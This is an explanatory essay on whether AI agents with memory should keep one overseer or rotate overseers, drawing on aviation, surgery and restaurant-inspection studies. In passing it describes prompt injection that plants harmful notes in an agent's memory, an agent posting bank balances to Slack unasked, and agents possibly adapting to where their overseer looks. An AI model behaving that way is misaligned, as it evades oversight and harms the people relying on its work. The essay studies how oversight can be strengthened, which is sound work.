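# Should the same person oversee an AI instance over time, or should overseers rotate?

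## What does it mean to oversee the same AI instance over time?

Human oversight of AI means supervising an AI system so that people notice its failures and can deal with them. AI agents have made this harder. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent in *Trustworthy agents in practice* as an AI model that decides for itself how to carry out a task. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs human input. Many agents now also keep notes from day to day, so one agent can do the same job for months. An agent's overseer is the person who reviews, approves, corrects or stops what it does.

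An organisation can keep the same overseer with an AI agent for a long time (a stable pairing) or change the overseer on a schedule or at random (rotation). Nobody has yet settled which catches more of the agent's errors and misconduct. Most of the evidence comes from people who check other people or work beside them, such as flight crews, surgical teams, inspectors, auditors and loan officers. To apply this evidence to AI, we first have to define "the same AI", whose meaning is less obvious than that of "the same pilot".

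### What lasts from one day to the next

A model is a program that takes in text or other data and produces text or actions. Its weights are the numbers, usually many billions, that the developer sets by training and that determine how the model responds. A developer can run any number of copies from one set of weights. An instance is one running copy, with its own conversation history and any memory it keeps. Accountants at two firms may use the same model and still oversee different instances.

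A session is one continuous stretch of work, such as a single conversation or task. The model can use the session's text while the session lasts, but no longer has it afterwards. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* says that on the company's hosting service for agents, each session starts fresh by default, and whatever the agent built up is lost when the session ends.

Memory bridges the gap. On that service, it is a folder of text files that the agent reads and writes with its ordinary file tools. Each file can hold up to 100 kilobytes and each folder up to 2,000 files, far more than an overseer would want to reread every month. A person can open and correct any file, and the service keeps every earlier version. ChatGPT's memory has become more automatic. OpenAI, its developer, describes an early form that saved a note only on a strong cue, such as a user's request to remember a trip. Since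 April 2025, the system has also assembled memories from past chats in the background, so it can accumulate notes that no user asked for.

Per-user training would go deeper than keeping notes, because it would change the model's weights, which nobody can read the way they can read a note. The big office products mostly don't seem to work this way. OpenAI promises in its *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) not to train on business data by default, so whatever such an agent retains about its overseer should normally be in notes and instructions. That could change. Hornstein, in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, reports on First Person Labs, a company founded on the view that models can become much more personal.

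The weights and the memory carry over from Monday to Tuesday, but the session does not. An instance that "works for six months" is a series of sessions linked by a memory. Even the weights may change in that time, since developers replace their models, and Anthropic notes that a single new generation can change what agents are able to do. An overseer who spent the spring learning which mistakes an agent tends to make may find in June that it makes different ones, even though its notes are the same. This has no close parallel in a cockpit or an audit.

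### Four arrangements

OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), for example, describes an agent that the company's accounting team built to prepare parts of the month-end close: journal entries, balance sheet reconciliations, and explanations of why figures moved. The agent also produces workpapers with the inputs and control totals that a reviewer needs.

Suppose a firm runs such an agent from January to June, overseen by one accountant at a time. In January the agent books a full year's software licence as a January cost, although the firm's policy is to spread such costs over twelve months. The accountant spots and corrects the mistake. What happens next depends on whether the accountant stays and whether the firm keeps the agent's memory.

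| | Memory kept | Memory cleared |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer stays** | Accountant and agent both carry their history forward | Only the accountant does |
| **Overseer changes** | Only the agent does | Neither does; the written records remain |

If the accountant stays and the firm keeps the agent's memory, the agent saves the correction and probably doesn't repeat the licence error. By June the accountant has learned that the agent handles payroll well but makes mistakes on foreign invoices, and spends more time checking the invoices. The agent's notes may also record that this accountant never opens the supporting file for an entry under $500. Whether agents adjust their work to such habits is an empirical question, but only this arrangement gives them months of notes on a person who still oversees them.

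If the accountant stays and the firm wipes the memory after each close, the licence error comes back in February and again in March. The accountant knows where to look and fixes it in a minute. Wiping the memory keeps the agent from accumulating notes on its overseer, but it also makes the agent repeat mistakes. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives some idea of how much memory can help. It reports that Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, used memory to cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97%. That figure comes from a product announcement, with no account of how Rakuten counted errors, so it is more likely a favourable case than a typical one.

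If a second accountant takes over in April and the agent's memory is left intact, the newcomer benefits from three months of corrections without having to repeat them, but also inherits the first accountant's misunderstandings. If the first accountant misread the policy on travel costs and corrected the agent to match, the agent will keep applying the misreading, and the newcomer may well assume it is house practice. The newcomer can read the agent's notes, which are in plain text, but the notes don't mark which entries are wrong.

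If the accountant is new and the AI's memory is empty, the April close looks much like the January one. The accountant has the logs, the workpapers and any notes the predecessor left. No one's blind spots carry over, but much useful knowledge is lost too.

Firms do not always make these two choices separately, because a product's design can determine one of them. OpenAI keeps an agent's memory per user when people work with it in ChatGPT, and per channel when they work with it in Slack, a workplace messaging service. In ChatGPT, a new overseer gets an agent without the previous overseer's notes, so rotating the person in effect clears the memory. In Slack, the notes stay with the channel when people join or leave. Anthropic leaves the choice to whoever builds the agent, and suggests one store per user, per team or per project. A firm that compared rotation with stable pairing in ChatGPT would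 change both the overseer and the memory, so it couldn't tell which had caused any difference.

### What overseers do

Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, divides oversight into steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing.

Steering happens before the agent starts, when the overseer gives instructions and sets limits, such as which ledgers the agent may open and whether it may post entries or only draft them. In Anthropic's products, a user can mark each kind of action as always allowed, needing approval, or blocked. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, offers similar settings. *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory* (Dotson, 2026) reports a company executive's example of an agent that can draft an email but cannot send it until a person has reviewed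 it.

Monitoring happens during the run, and much of it is approving actions. By default, OpenAI requires human approval before an office agent changes anything in another system, though the person who builds the agent can relax this requirement. A long task may involve dozens of approval requests, and Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to them. Its coding product, Claude Code, therefore offers a mode that lets the user approve a whole plan in advance and still step in later.

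Auditing comes afterwards, and reading the output is the easy part. One of the laboratory's test tasks asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent's answer fell within the permitted margin, and the researchers at first counted it as a success. They discovered only when they reviewed the agent's steps that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to be close to average. The same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer with another batch of flies.

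Checking the steps takes a lot of time, though. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. No overseer reads that much for every small task, so overseers have to choose where to look. Experience with a particular agent might help them choose, or it might narrow where they look.

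An agent's memory is another thing for its overseer to read. Anthropic warns that hidden instructions in a web page or document can lead an agent to save a harmful note, which the agent then trusts in later sessions. In the accounting example, a doctored invoice in January could plant a note that distorts the June close, and an overseer who checked only June's workpapers would see the distortion but not its cause.

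These activities serve three distinct purposes: preventing errors, catching them, and reporting them. A block on posting entries prevents a wrong posting even when the accountant is tired. Catching a wrong draft depends on the accountant's attention. Reporting depends on what the accountant does next. If they fix a mistake without telling anyone, the books are right but the firm learns nothing about its agent. A long pairing could affect each of these purposes differently. For example, an accountant who knows the agent well may write better instructions, leaving fewer errors to catch.

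### Catch rates and false alarms

The catch rate is the share of errors or violations that an overseer detects. A false alarm is a flag on something that was fine.

Suppose the agent prepares 1,000 journal entries in six months and gets 40 of them wrong. The accountant flags 50 entries, of which 30 are wrong and 20 are sound. The catch rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%. The false alarm rate is 20 out of the 960 sound entries, or about 2%. Even at that low rate, two in every five flags wasted someone's time. Both measures are needed, because an overseer who flagged all 1,000 entries would have a perfect catch rate and be of no use.

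In ordinary work, nobody knows the total of 40 errors. The firm sees the 30 that the accountant found, and the other 10 stay hidden until someone else looks or something goes wrong. This makes it very hard to tell whether the accountant's catch rate is changing. Suppose the accountant finds 8 errors in January and 3 in June. If the agent made 10 errors in January and, thanks to its memory, only 4 in June, the catch rate barely changed, from 80% to 75%. If the agent still made 10 errors in June, the catch rate fell to 30%. The accountant's record is the same in both cases, so the firm needs an independent count to tell them apart, either from a second reviewer or from errors planted on purpose.

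### Who supervises agents with memory in late 2026

Agents that keep a memory became ordinary consumer products during 2026. On September 29, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on assistants that take on continuing responsibilities. By December 2, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, they were available worldwide on the Plus, Pro and Business plans, and on by default for Enterprise customers. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) compares them with OpenClaw, Grok Bots and Meta's Muse. In late October, six weeks after its launch, Muse was still at the top of Apple's App Store (Siegler, 2026, *Profoundly Proactive*).

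Companies that sell to businesses are also adding memory to their agents. Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's North 2 puts AI agents on a budget and gives* that Cohere added memory across sessions to its agent platform in October. Salesforce announced its own version on December 3. Coding agents had memory earlier. Claude Code takes notes on its users' preferences and feedback, and Anthropic says they use it for an average of 20 hours a week. Availability is a poor guide to how many people keep one agent going for months, but many people clearly can.

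For most of these agents, the overseer is the user. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a setup in which the user sets a dot's goals and defines what it may do on its own, and a separate check runs before it acts. A personal assistant therefore keeps both its memory and the same overseer over time. This arrangement came about because it is convenient, and nobody chose it as the safest way to catch mistakes.

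Arrangements in offices are more mixed. OpenAI lets anyone on its accounting team use the month-end agent, while administrators control access, can inspect every run and can suspend an agent. People use a shared agent in no planned order, which is a loose kind of rotation, and quite possibly none of them sees overseeing it as their job. Salesforce's memory further loosens the link between overseer and agent, because it can carry what a customer tells a sales agent over to a marketing agent. One person then supervises work based on notes made under someone else's supervision. Passi and Singh object more generally that builders treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the means to supervise well.

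The stakes can be personal. WebWire's *Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?* relays a 2026 case from Business Insider in which an executive set up an agent to review some bank accounts each month, and the agent posted the balances to the company's Slack. A rule requiring approval before any posting would have prevented this, whereas an overseer who read the log afterwards could only have discovered it.

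### Two rival expectations

Familiarity may improve an overseer's judgement. Someone who has seen five closes knows what a normal one looks like, remembers which corrections lasted, and can focus limited attention on the places where the agent tends to fail. Passi and Singh list knowledge of a system's capabilities and limits among the conditions for effective oversight, and some of that knowledge probably comes only with time.

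Familiarity could also make overseers less attentive. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argues in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and soon a poor one. Passi and Singh stress the importance of knowledge, but they expect a similar decline because overseers tend to relax when an agent is nearly always right.

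Anthropic's data on Claude Code users show how hard it is to choose between these from ordinary records. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. Resilient Cyber interprets this as a deliberate change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts less weight on the rise in interruptions than on the greater freedom experienced users give the agent. The figures measure experience with the product, not time spent with one instance and its memory. They also don't count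 the errors users missed, so an interruption might mark a problem that a skilled user caught early or one that a less watchful user noticed late.

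## Do people who know each other well catch more of each other's errors?

Two pilots check each other's work throughout a flight, and a surgeon and an anaesthetist do much the same during an operation. Researchers have used accident files, hospital records, flight simulators and cockpit observers to study whether such pairs do better when they know each other. They use the term "team familiarity" for how much the members of a team have worked together before.

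Some of these researchers counted the errors that teams made, some measured how well teams caught them, and others counted the harm that followed. A team can improve on one of these measures without improving on another. Suppose a crew of strangers makes four errors per flight and catches half of them, which leaves two. A familiar crew makes three errors and also catches half, which leaves one and a half. The familiar crew is safer because it makes fewer errors, but it is no better at catching them. An overseer's job is mostly to check, so the studies of how well teams catch errors matter most here, and there are few of them.

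### Errors made

In a NASA experiment on fatigue, Foushee, Lauber and colleagues (1986, *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3*) had 20 volunteer airline crews fly a full simulated flight. Half flew it two to three hours after finishing three days of dense short-haul work, and the other half after at least three days off. The post-duty crews were more tired, but an expert observer rated their flying as significantly better, and they talked to each other more.

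Michael Schrage's book *Serious Play*, quoted on the blog Isegoria, describes a study of tired and rested flight crews. Bad weather forced the crews to abandon a landing, and then the hydraulics failed, so they had to choose another airport and extend the landing gear and flaps by hand. Most of the tired crews had just spent three days flying together, while most of the rested crews had not flown together recently. When the researchers reanalysed their data, they found that having recently flown together mattered far more than fatigue.

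That reanalysis is suggestive, but it covers only 20 crews, grouped in a way the researchers had not planned. The crews who knew each other had just flown together for three days, so they may have done better because each pilot was in practice. An experiment designed to test familiarity would have had the pilots in the unfamiliar crews fly just as much beforehand with other partners.

Thomas and Petrilli (2006), in *Crew Familiarity*, observed crews on 154 ordinary flights at a commercial airline instead of in a simulator. On 31% of the flights, the crew had not flown together recently. These crews made errors at a higher rate than familiar crews, and the types of errors also differed.

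By contrast, *Crew resource management* (Barker, Clothier and colleagues, 1996) found more minor errors among US Air Force tanker crews, who refuel other aircraft in flight, when the crew members routinely flew together. The study compared nine fixed crews, whose members flew together indefinitely, with eight formed crews, whose members team up for a short time and then disperse. All of them flew the same simulated mission, which included an emergency. The fixed crews made 4.4 minor errors per mission and the formed crews made 2.6. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. Barker and colleagues raise the possibility of a "familiarity decline", in which crews get worse once they know each other too well. However, they found no difference in major errors or teamwork behaviour, and one positive result among several comparisons is weak evidence.

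These results may be compatible. Thomas and Petrilli compared crews who had recently flown together with crews who hadn't, whereas Barker and colleagues compared long partnerships with short ones. Errors could fall over a crew's first few flights together and rise again after months. But neither study followed the same crews over time, so this pattern is a guess based on two comparisons from different kinds of flying.

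Leedom and Simon brought together three studies of military aviators. In two of them, crews received standardised training in specific coordination behaviours. The third tested battle rostering, the practice of keeping the same people together as a crew. Training produced better coordination and task performance than fixed pairing did, though differences between the studies could account for part of the gap. An organisation may still be able to get many of the benefits of a stable pair by teaching people how to work with any partner.

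### Errors caught

Thomas and Petrilli's observers also recorded how crews managed errors after making them, and familiarity made no significant difference. Crews with better non-technical performance, which includes communication and teamwork, managed their errors better, but familiar crews did not score higher on non-technical performance.

From this Thomas and Petrilli conclude that their data do not support the idea that unfamiliar crews fly at higher risk. That seems too strong, because a crew that makes more errors and handles the same share of them will leave more unhandled, which raises risk unless the extra errors are trivial. Also, only about 48 flights had an unfamiliar crew, so the study could have missed a modest difference in error management. It is still the most direct evidence available on whether familiar pairs catch more errors, and it found no sign that they do.

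Pilots expect familiarity to help. *Error Management Training* (Thomas and Petrilli, 2004) used interviews with 14 experienced instructors and check captains to identify nine things that help a pilot detect errors, including familiarity with the other pilot. It also cites observational audits in which crews failed to detect up to half of their own errors. With that much room for familiar crews to do better, a lack of missed errors is unlikely to explain the null result on the 154 flights.

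The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, reviewed 37 cases from 1978 to 1990 in which it had blamed the crew at least in part. Its report, *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), lists 302 errors in those cases. Seventy of them were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's error, and 31 of the 37 cases included at least one such failure.

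The pilots challenged procedural errors much more often than tactical decision errors, such as continuing an approach that the captain should have abandoned. They left 11 of 73 procedural errors unchallenged, compared with 28 of 51 tactical decision errors. The investigators could not tell whether the second pilot had failed to notice an error or had noticed it and said nothing. Familiarity might well help with only one of these failures.

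### Accidents on first flights

The NTSB also checked how long the captain and first officer had been flying together, which it could establish for fewer than half of the cases. They were on their first flight together in 7 of 16 cases (44%) and on their first day together in 11 of 15 (73%).

Those percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often crews are new to each other on flights that end safely. The NTSB made a rough estimate using four airlines' figures for the average length of a pairing in one month of 1993. If a crew flies n flights together before splitting up, 1 in n of its flights is its first together, which gave estimates between 2.8% and 10.5% for first flights. Two airlines had data for first days, which gave 6.8% and 30.3%.

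From these figures it is possible to work out how much riskier a first flight would be. Let a be the share of accidents that happened on a first flight, and p the share of all flights that are first flights. The accident rate on first flights is then proportional to a/p, and the rate on later flights to (1 − a)/(1 − p). Dividing one by the other gives the risk ratio:

risk ratio = (a / (1 − a)) ÷ (p / (1 − p))

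With a = 7/16, the top part is 7/9, or about 0.78. The answer then depends on which airline supplies p.

| Airline supplying the base rate | First flights as a share of all flights | Implied risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Major airline 1 | 2.8% | 27 |
| Major airline 2 | 3.9% | 19 |
| Small cargo airline | 7.1% | 10 |
| Small passenger airline | 10.5% | 7 |

The same sum for first days gives about 6 with one airline's figures and 38 with the other's.

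The ratio of 27 is very uncertain because it rests on only 16 accidents. The 95% confidence interval around 44% runs from about 20% to 70%, which by itself stretches the risk ratio from about 2 to about 80. The other 21 accidents are missing information on whether the crew was new. If investigators were more likely to record this when the crew was new, the 16 known cases would overstate the risk. In the extreme case where none of the other 21 accidents happened on a first flight, the ratio would fall to between 2 and 8.

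The base rates also come from a single month, three years after the last accident in the study, and from airlines that may differ from the ones that had the accidents. In a letter about the study, the NTSB called its comparison flights "illustrative examples". In addition, most of the first officers in the accidents had held that position for less than a year. If new first officers change partners more often than experienced ones, some of the apparent danger of unfamiliarity is due to inexperience.

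Despite these problems, the direction of the effect is probably right, because even the pessimistic estimates are 2 or above and the NASA experiment points the same way. The size of the effect is not reliable. The excess of accidents on first flights also doesn't show whether new crews make more errors, miss more errors, or recover from them more slowly.

### Complications and deaths in surgery

Surgery offers far larger samples. Julie Hallet, a surgeon in Toronto, and colleagues analysed 711,005 high-risk planned operations in Ontario between 2009 and 2019. They measured how many times a year the surgeon and the anaesthetist had done that type of procedure together over the previous four years. The University of Toronto's *Surgeon-anesthesiologist teams with prior experience working together linked to fewer patient complications* reports that in gastrointestinal, spine and gynaecological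 cancer surgery, each additional procedure a pair had done together per year was associated with 3 to 8% lower odds of a severe complication within 90 days.

In most kinds of surgery, however, the link didn't appear. Danford (2025), in *Study*, lists seven specialties with no statistically significant association: cardiac, lung, head and neck, vascular, neurological, genitourinary and orthopaedic. Hallet suggests that some teams are already familiar enough. Pairs in cardiac and orthopaedic surgery shared an average of nine and eight procedures a year, compared with three or fewer for most other operations, so one more shared procedure may add little. This explanation is reasonable for those two specialties, and perhaps for lung surgery, where pairs also worked together more. It doesn't obviously explain vascular or neurological surgery, where pairs seem to have worked together about as little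 as pairs in the specialties that showed a benefit.

Studies of heart surgery elsewhere have had mixed results, though they should also find little effect of familiarity if Hallet is right about cardiac teams. *Evaluating the Impact of Operative Team Familiarity on Cardiac Surgery Outcomes* (Awtry, Abernathy and colleagues, 2023) used records of 113,020 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. After adjustment for risk, patients of familiar pairs, who had a median of eight shared operations in the previous six months, had 11% lower odds of death or complications than patients of unfamiliar pairs, who had none. *The Association Between Surgeon–Anesthesiologist Dyad Familiarity and Operative Mortality* (2026) covers 16,811 cases at one large academic centre. The odds of death were 1.9 times as high for patients of the least familiar fifth of pairs as for patients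 of the most familiar fifth.

By contrast, Bauer, Janda and colleagues (2024), in *Multicenter Analysis of the Relationship Between Operative Team Familiarity and Safety*, found no such link in 13,581 operations at three hospitals. In the raw figures, 17.9% of patients with the least familiar teams died or had a major complication, compared with 16.0% of those with the most familiar. The gap disappeared after adjustment for risk, which suggests that the familiar teams had somewhat lower-risk patients. Patients still spent two minutes less on the heart-lung machine for each additional operation that team members had, on average, shared.

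The results may differ partly because the studies defined unfamiliarity differently. Awtry and colleagues compared experienced pairs with pairs most of whom had not operated together in the past six months. In the three-hospital study, the least familiar third had already shared up to six operations, averaged over the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the perfusionist, who runs the heart-lung machine. If most of the benefit comes from the first few operations, a comparison that starts later would miss it.

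A French study of surgeons and their assistants fits that idea. *The influence of familiarity between the surgeon and their assistant* (Dey, Duclos and colleagues, 2025) followed 8,546 operations by 1,109 pairs at four university hospitals. Over a pair's first 15 operations together, the estimated share of patients with a serious adverse event fell from 23.0% to 16.5%, and the share who needed an unplanned second operation fell from 8.8% to 5.2%.

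The shape of the curve is less certain than it looks, because the researchers fitted a logarithmic function, which always rises or falls fast at first and then flattens, whatever the data. Sheng, Zhan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comment on "The influence of familiarity between the surgeon and their assistant"* that the researchers also excluded pairs with more than 50 operations together. The study therefore couldn't have shown whether outcomes level off or get worse later.

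Sheng and colleagues also worry that hospitals may give familiar teams the safer cases, and the raw figures from the three cardiac hospitals suggest that this happens. The opposite can also happen. *Impact of Greater Surgeon–Anaesthetist Familiarity on Post-Operative Outcomes* describes a trend at a British cancer centre in which familiar pairs took on more high-risk patients without a significant rise in deaths. A comparison that didn't adjust for risk would have understated the benefit of familiarity there. All of these studies are observational, so their conclusions depend heavily on how well they adjust for risk.

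Operating with a familiar partner probably helps patients somewhat, mostly compared with operating with a near stranger. But these studies measured complications, deaths and operating time, not how many errors team members caught in each other's work.

### Why familiarity might help, and why it might not

Most researchers attribute the benefit to shared mental models, meaning that team members have the same understanding of the task, who does what, and what should happen next. Hallet told reporters that familiar pairs anticipate each other's needs and manage crises better. *Team member familiarity and team effectiveness in the operating room* (2024) gives this some support. In questionnaires at two Dutch hospitals, staff who knew their colleagues better rated their teams as more effective, partly because they felt they shared an understanding of the work. But the staff were rating their own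 teams, and people may well overrate a team they enjoy.

The speed results fit this explanation too. *Estimating the effect of familiarity in surgical teams on procedure time* links shorter operations to surgeons who know their scrub nurse, the person who hands over instruments. *Team members' reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery* cites a study in which operations took about 40 minutes less once the surgeon had done at least 40 with the same team. It also cites research that links familiarity to fewer repeated or unclear requests. Having the right clamp ready before the surgeon asks is good coordination, but it doesn't show that the nurse would notice if the surgeon were about to cut in the wrong place.

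Shared expectations could sometimes help people notice errors. Of the 70 unchallenged errors in the NTSB's accident files, 39 were errors of omission, in which a pilot failed to do something. Only someone who expected the action can notice that it was omitted, so a first officer who knows how a captain normally flies an approach is more likely to spot a missing step. But if both pilots expect the same wrong thing, neither will notice the error, though a stranger with different habits might.

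Another explanation is that people find it easier to speak up to someone they know. The NTSB suggests that a first officer may hold back because questioning a captain's decision can look like an attack on the captain's authority. Correcting a missed switch is less awkward, which may be why procedural errors drew more challenges. Staff in the robot-assisted surgery simulations agreed that familiar colleagues improve teamwork, and earlier interviews with orthopaedic teams described an atmosphere of "fellowship and safety". That atmosphere could make it easier to say "stop", but it could also make people reluctant to spoil a good working relationship. None of these studies measured which effect is larger.

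Over-trust would have the opposite effect. Someone who has seen a colleague get things right many times has good reason to check less, and this will usually do no harm. Over-trust is a plausible explanation for the extra minor errors of the fixed tanker crews, but Barker and colleagues did not measure trust or checking, so it remains a hypothesis.

In a simulator experiment, Martinez (2015), *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Team Coordination*, had experts rate how well US Coast Guard helicopter crews monitored and backed each other up, but did not measure how long the pilots had known each other. The crews flew some take-offs by hand and some with automation, and their level of monitoring was related to which they used. How closely crew members monitor each other may therefore depend on whether the flying is automated as well as on who their crewmates are.

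Researchers disagree about whether anything can replace time together. Hallet says that protocols cannot reproduce the effect of team stability, and that hospitals get it only by having the same people work together more often. The military training studies suggest otherwise, and Sheng and colleagues propose testing whether simulation or structured briefings could speed up this process for new teams. Hallet's data don't settle the question, because they don't compare familiar pairs with unfamiliar pairs who had special training. Stable pairs may also have a drawback that outcome studies miss. In a commentary on the Ontario results, Jasmine Hwang and Rachel Kelz of the University of Pennsylvania warn that doctors who always work with the same partner could become less ready to work with anyone else.

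### From a crew to an overseer

Two pilots fly the same plane, and a crash endangers both. A surgeon and an anaesthetist don't face their patient's risks, but they treat the patient together, and both will have to explain a death. An accountant who reviews an AI agent's journal entries, by contrast, is there to form a separate judgement of work the agent has already done or is about to do. Anything that brings the accountant and the agent closer together helps with the work but may weaken the accountant's review.

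Some of the benefit of familiarity probably carries over to overseeing an AI. Better instructions and remembered corrections should both reduce the errors made, which is where the cockpit evidence for familiarity is strongest. The benefit from speaking up probably carries over much less. An accountant can reject an agent's draft without challenging a superior or embarrassing a friend, so they have less need of familiarity to speak up.

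Shared expectations are less clearly helpful to an overseer than to a crew. In the earlier example, the accountant caught 30 of the accounting agent's 40 errors in the first six months. Suppose that over the next six months the agent's memory cuts its errors to 20. Eight of these occur because the accountant taught the agent a misreading of the travel policy, so the accountant sees nothing wrong with them. Of the other 12, the accountant catches 9, the same 75% as before.

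The agent now makes half as many errors, but 11 get through instead of 10 because the overall catch rate has fallen from 75% to 45%. The numbers are invented, but they show how a pair can get better at working together while getting worse at checking. A new accountant who had read the policy correctly would have caught most of the eight. Smoother coordination may well justify missing more errors in a cockpit or an operating theatre, where the work has to happen in real time and poor coordination is itself dangerous. Someone reviewing journal entries at a desk gains less from it.

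An AI agent and its overseer can also build up shared experience much faster than a surgical pair. They can complete 50 tasks in a week, while a familiar pair in the surgical studies might have done eight operations together in six months, and the French curve stops at 50. Most of the human evidence therefore corresponds to the first days of an AI pairing, when familiarity seems to help most. The closest evidence here on an overseer in the sixth month comes from the nine fixed tanker crews.

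All of this evidence is also about honest mistakes. The NTSB defines an error as an inadequate response to the situation and says the word implies no bad motive. A first officer who knows the captain well is watching someone who wants the error caught. None of these studies tested how familiarity affects error-catching when the party being watched would gain from an error going unnoticed.

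## Does an inspector who returns find less?

Restaurants, factories and medical-device plants usually gain when an inspector overlooks a violation. Inspectors also review work without taking part in it, as AI overseers do.

### Restaurants in Florida

*A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) analyzes 426,831 inspections of 60,976 restaurants by 358 inspectors from Florida's Division of Hotels and Restaurants between July 2003 and March 2010. The inspectors arrive unannounced and check 55 items, from food temperature to fire extinguishers. In 27% of the inspections, the inspector was visiting that restaurant for the first time.

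New inspectors reported an average of 9.36 violations, 27% more than the 7.38 reported by returning inspectors. The gap was largest for critical violations, such as vermin or faulty exits (37%), and smallest for non-critical ones (22%), so new inspectors weren't just reporting more minor problems.

The number of violations jumps when a new inspector arrives, drops sharply on that inspector's second visit, and then barely changes until another inspector takes over. For a typical restaurant, Jin and Lee's regression predicts about 0.29 fewer critical violations on an inspector's second visit than on the first, but only 0.013 fewer on the third than on the second.

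Nearly all of the drop in findings comes on an inspector's second visit, so rotation produces extra findings mainly on first visits. Florida's inspections were about six months apart, but an accountant who reviews an AI agent's work every day makes a second visit on the second day. If the drop depends on the number of visits, changing the accountant every month would provide only one fresh review a month. If attention fades with time instead, monthly changes would help more, but the Florida data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

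The way the division assigns inspectors doesn't seem to explain the cycle. New inspectors would find more violations without being more attentive if the division sent them to its dirtiest restaurants, but Jin and Lee found that a restaurant with more violations was, if anything, slightly less likely to get a new inspector next time. Inspectors mostly work near their homes, and restaurants often get a new one because an inspector has retired or the division has hired someone. When Jin and Lee used only the changes of inspector predicted by local retirements and hiring, new inspectors still found more violations. They also think bribery is an unlikely explanation, since only 1.6% of regular inspections lead to a fine and a separate branch sets the amount.

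### Fading attention and targeted compliance

One of the two mechanisms Jin and Lee propose is that the inspector's attention fades. A new inspector doesn't know the kitchen and checks all of it. On the next visit, the same inspector goes to the places that had problems last time and spends less effort on the rest. This may be a sensible use of limited time, or the inspector may be reluctant to contradict an earlier report. Jin and Lee don't try to distinguish between these explanations.

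The other mechanism is targeted compliance, in which the restaurant adapts to the inspector. Suppose an inspector is strict about bathrooms and lenient about food temperature. An owner who expects the same inspector back will scrub the bathroom and neglect the fridge. The returning inspector finds few violations, and then a new one who cares about food temperature finds many.

These mechanisms make different predictions about the previous inspector. If attention fades, a new inspector should find more no matter who came before. If restaurants target their compliance, a new inspector should find especially many violations in areas where they are stricter than their predecessor. To test this, Jin and Lee estimated how strict each inspector was across all the restaurants they visited, separately for critical violations, non-critical violations and "risk factors", which mostly concern how staff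 handle food. In simplified form, their model is:

log(expected violations) = a × new + s + b × (s − s′) + other terms

"New" is 1 on an inspector's first visit and 0 otherwise. The current inspector's strictness is s, and the previous inspector's is s′. a measures fading attention, and b measures targeted compliance. When the same inspector returns, s and s′ are equal, so the b term is zero. The other terms account for factors such as the restaurant, the date, and the number of visits the previous inspector had made.

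The results imply that a new inspector reports 17.5% more critical violations, 14.6% more risk factors and 12.7% more non-critical violations than an inspector on a second visit. Jin and Lee attribute this gap to attention, which would account for between half and two-thirds of the raw 27%. Targeted compliance has a much smaller effect. It adds only 1.9% to the number of critical violations found by a new inspector who is 65% stricter on them than the previous one. For risk factors, b is indistinguishable from zero, and for non-critical violations it has the wrong sign.

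This is weaker evidence against targeted compliance than it looks, because the model uses only three broad categories. Fire extinguishers and vermin are both critical items, so an inspector who cares about extinguishers can look identical in the model to one who cares about vermin. If a restaurant had adapted to the first inspector, the second would find extra violations, and the model's estimate of the effect of attention would include them.

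Jin and Lee checked for this by running the model separately on four common items. New inspectors reported between 3.8% and 16.7% more violations of each item, and Jin and Lee conclude that inspectors' preferences for particular items explain only a small part of the effect. That conclusion is fair for some of the items, but the gap for the cleanliness of surfaces that touch food was 3.8%, compared with 12.7% for non-critical violations as a whole. Restaurants also fix what the last report listed, so a returning inspector finds those problems gone, while a new one may notice different ones. The range of 13 to 18% is therefore probably an upper bound on the effect of fading attention.

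The distinction matters for AI oversight because the remedies differ. If an overseer has stopped looking hard, anything that refreshes their attention should help. It won't help if they are looking as hard as ever but the agent has learned to be careful in the places they check. The small effect in Florida is a poor guide to whether an AI system would adapt to its reviewer, because a restaurant sees its inspector only about twice a year and may get someone else next time, while an agent with memory can record its overseer's corrections every day.

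### Fewer findings or better conduct?

A returning inspector might find fewer violations because the restaurant has fixed the problems that inspectors pointed out. The cycle in Florida suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because the next new inspector should also find fewer violations in a cleaner kitchen, but the number jumps again. Some of the improvement may still be real but limited to what a particular inspector cares about. For example, a restaurant may keep its bathroom clean only as long as the inspector who cares about it keeps coming.

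Factory audits show how large the real improvement might be. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried them out between 2004 and 2009, mostly to tell brands whether their suppliers followed rules on things such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. When the audit team included someone who had audited the factory before, it reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5.

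That is much smaller than the gap in Florida. One reason may be that a team counted as familiar if even one member had returned. Almost two-thirds of the audits involved at least two auditors, so a familiar team could still include someone new to the factory.

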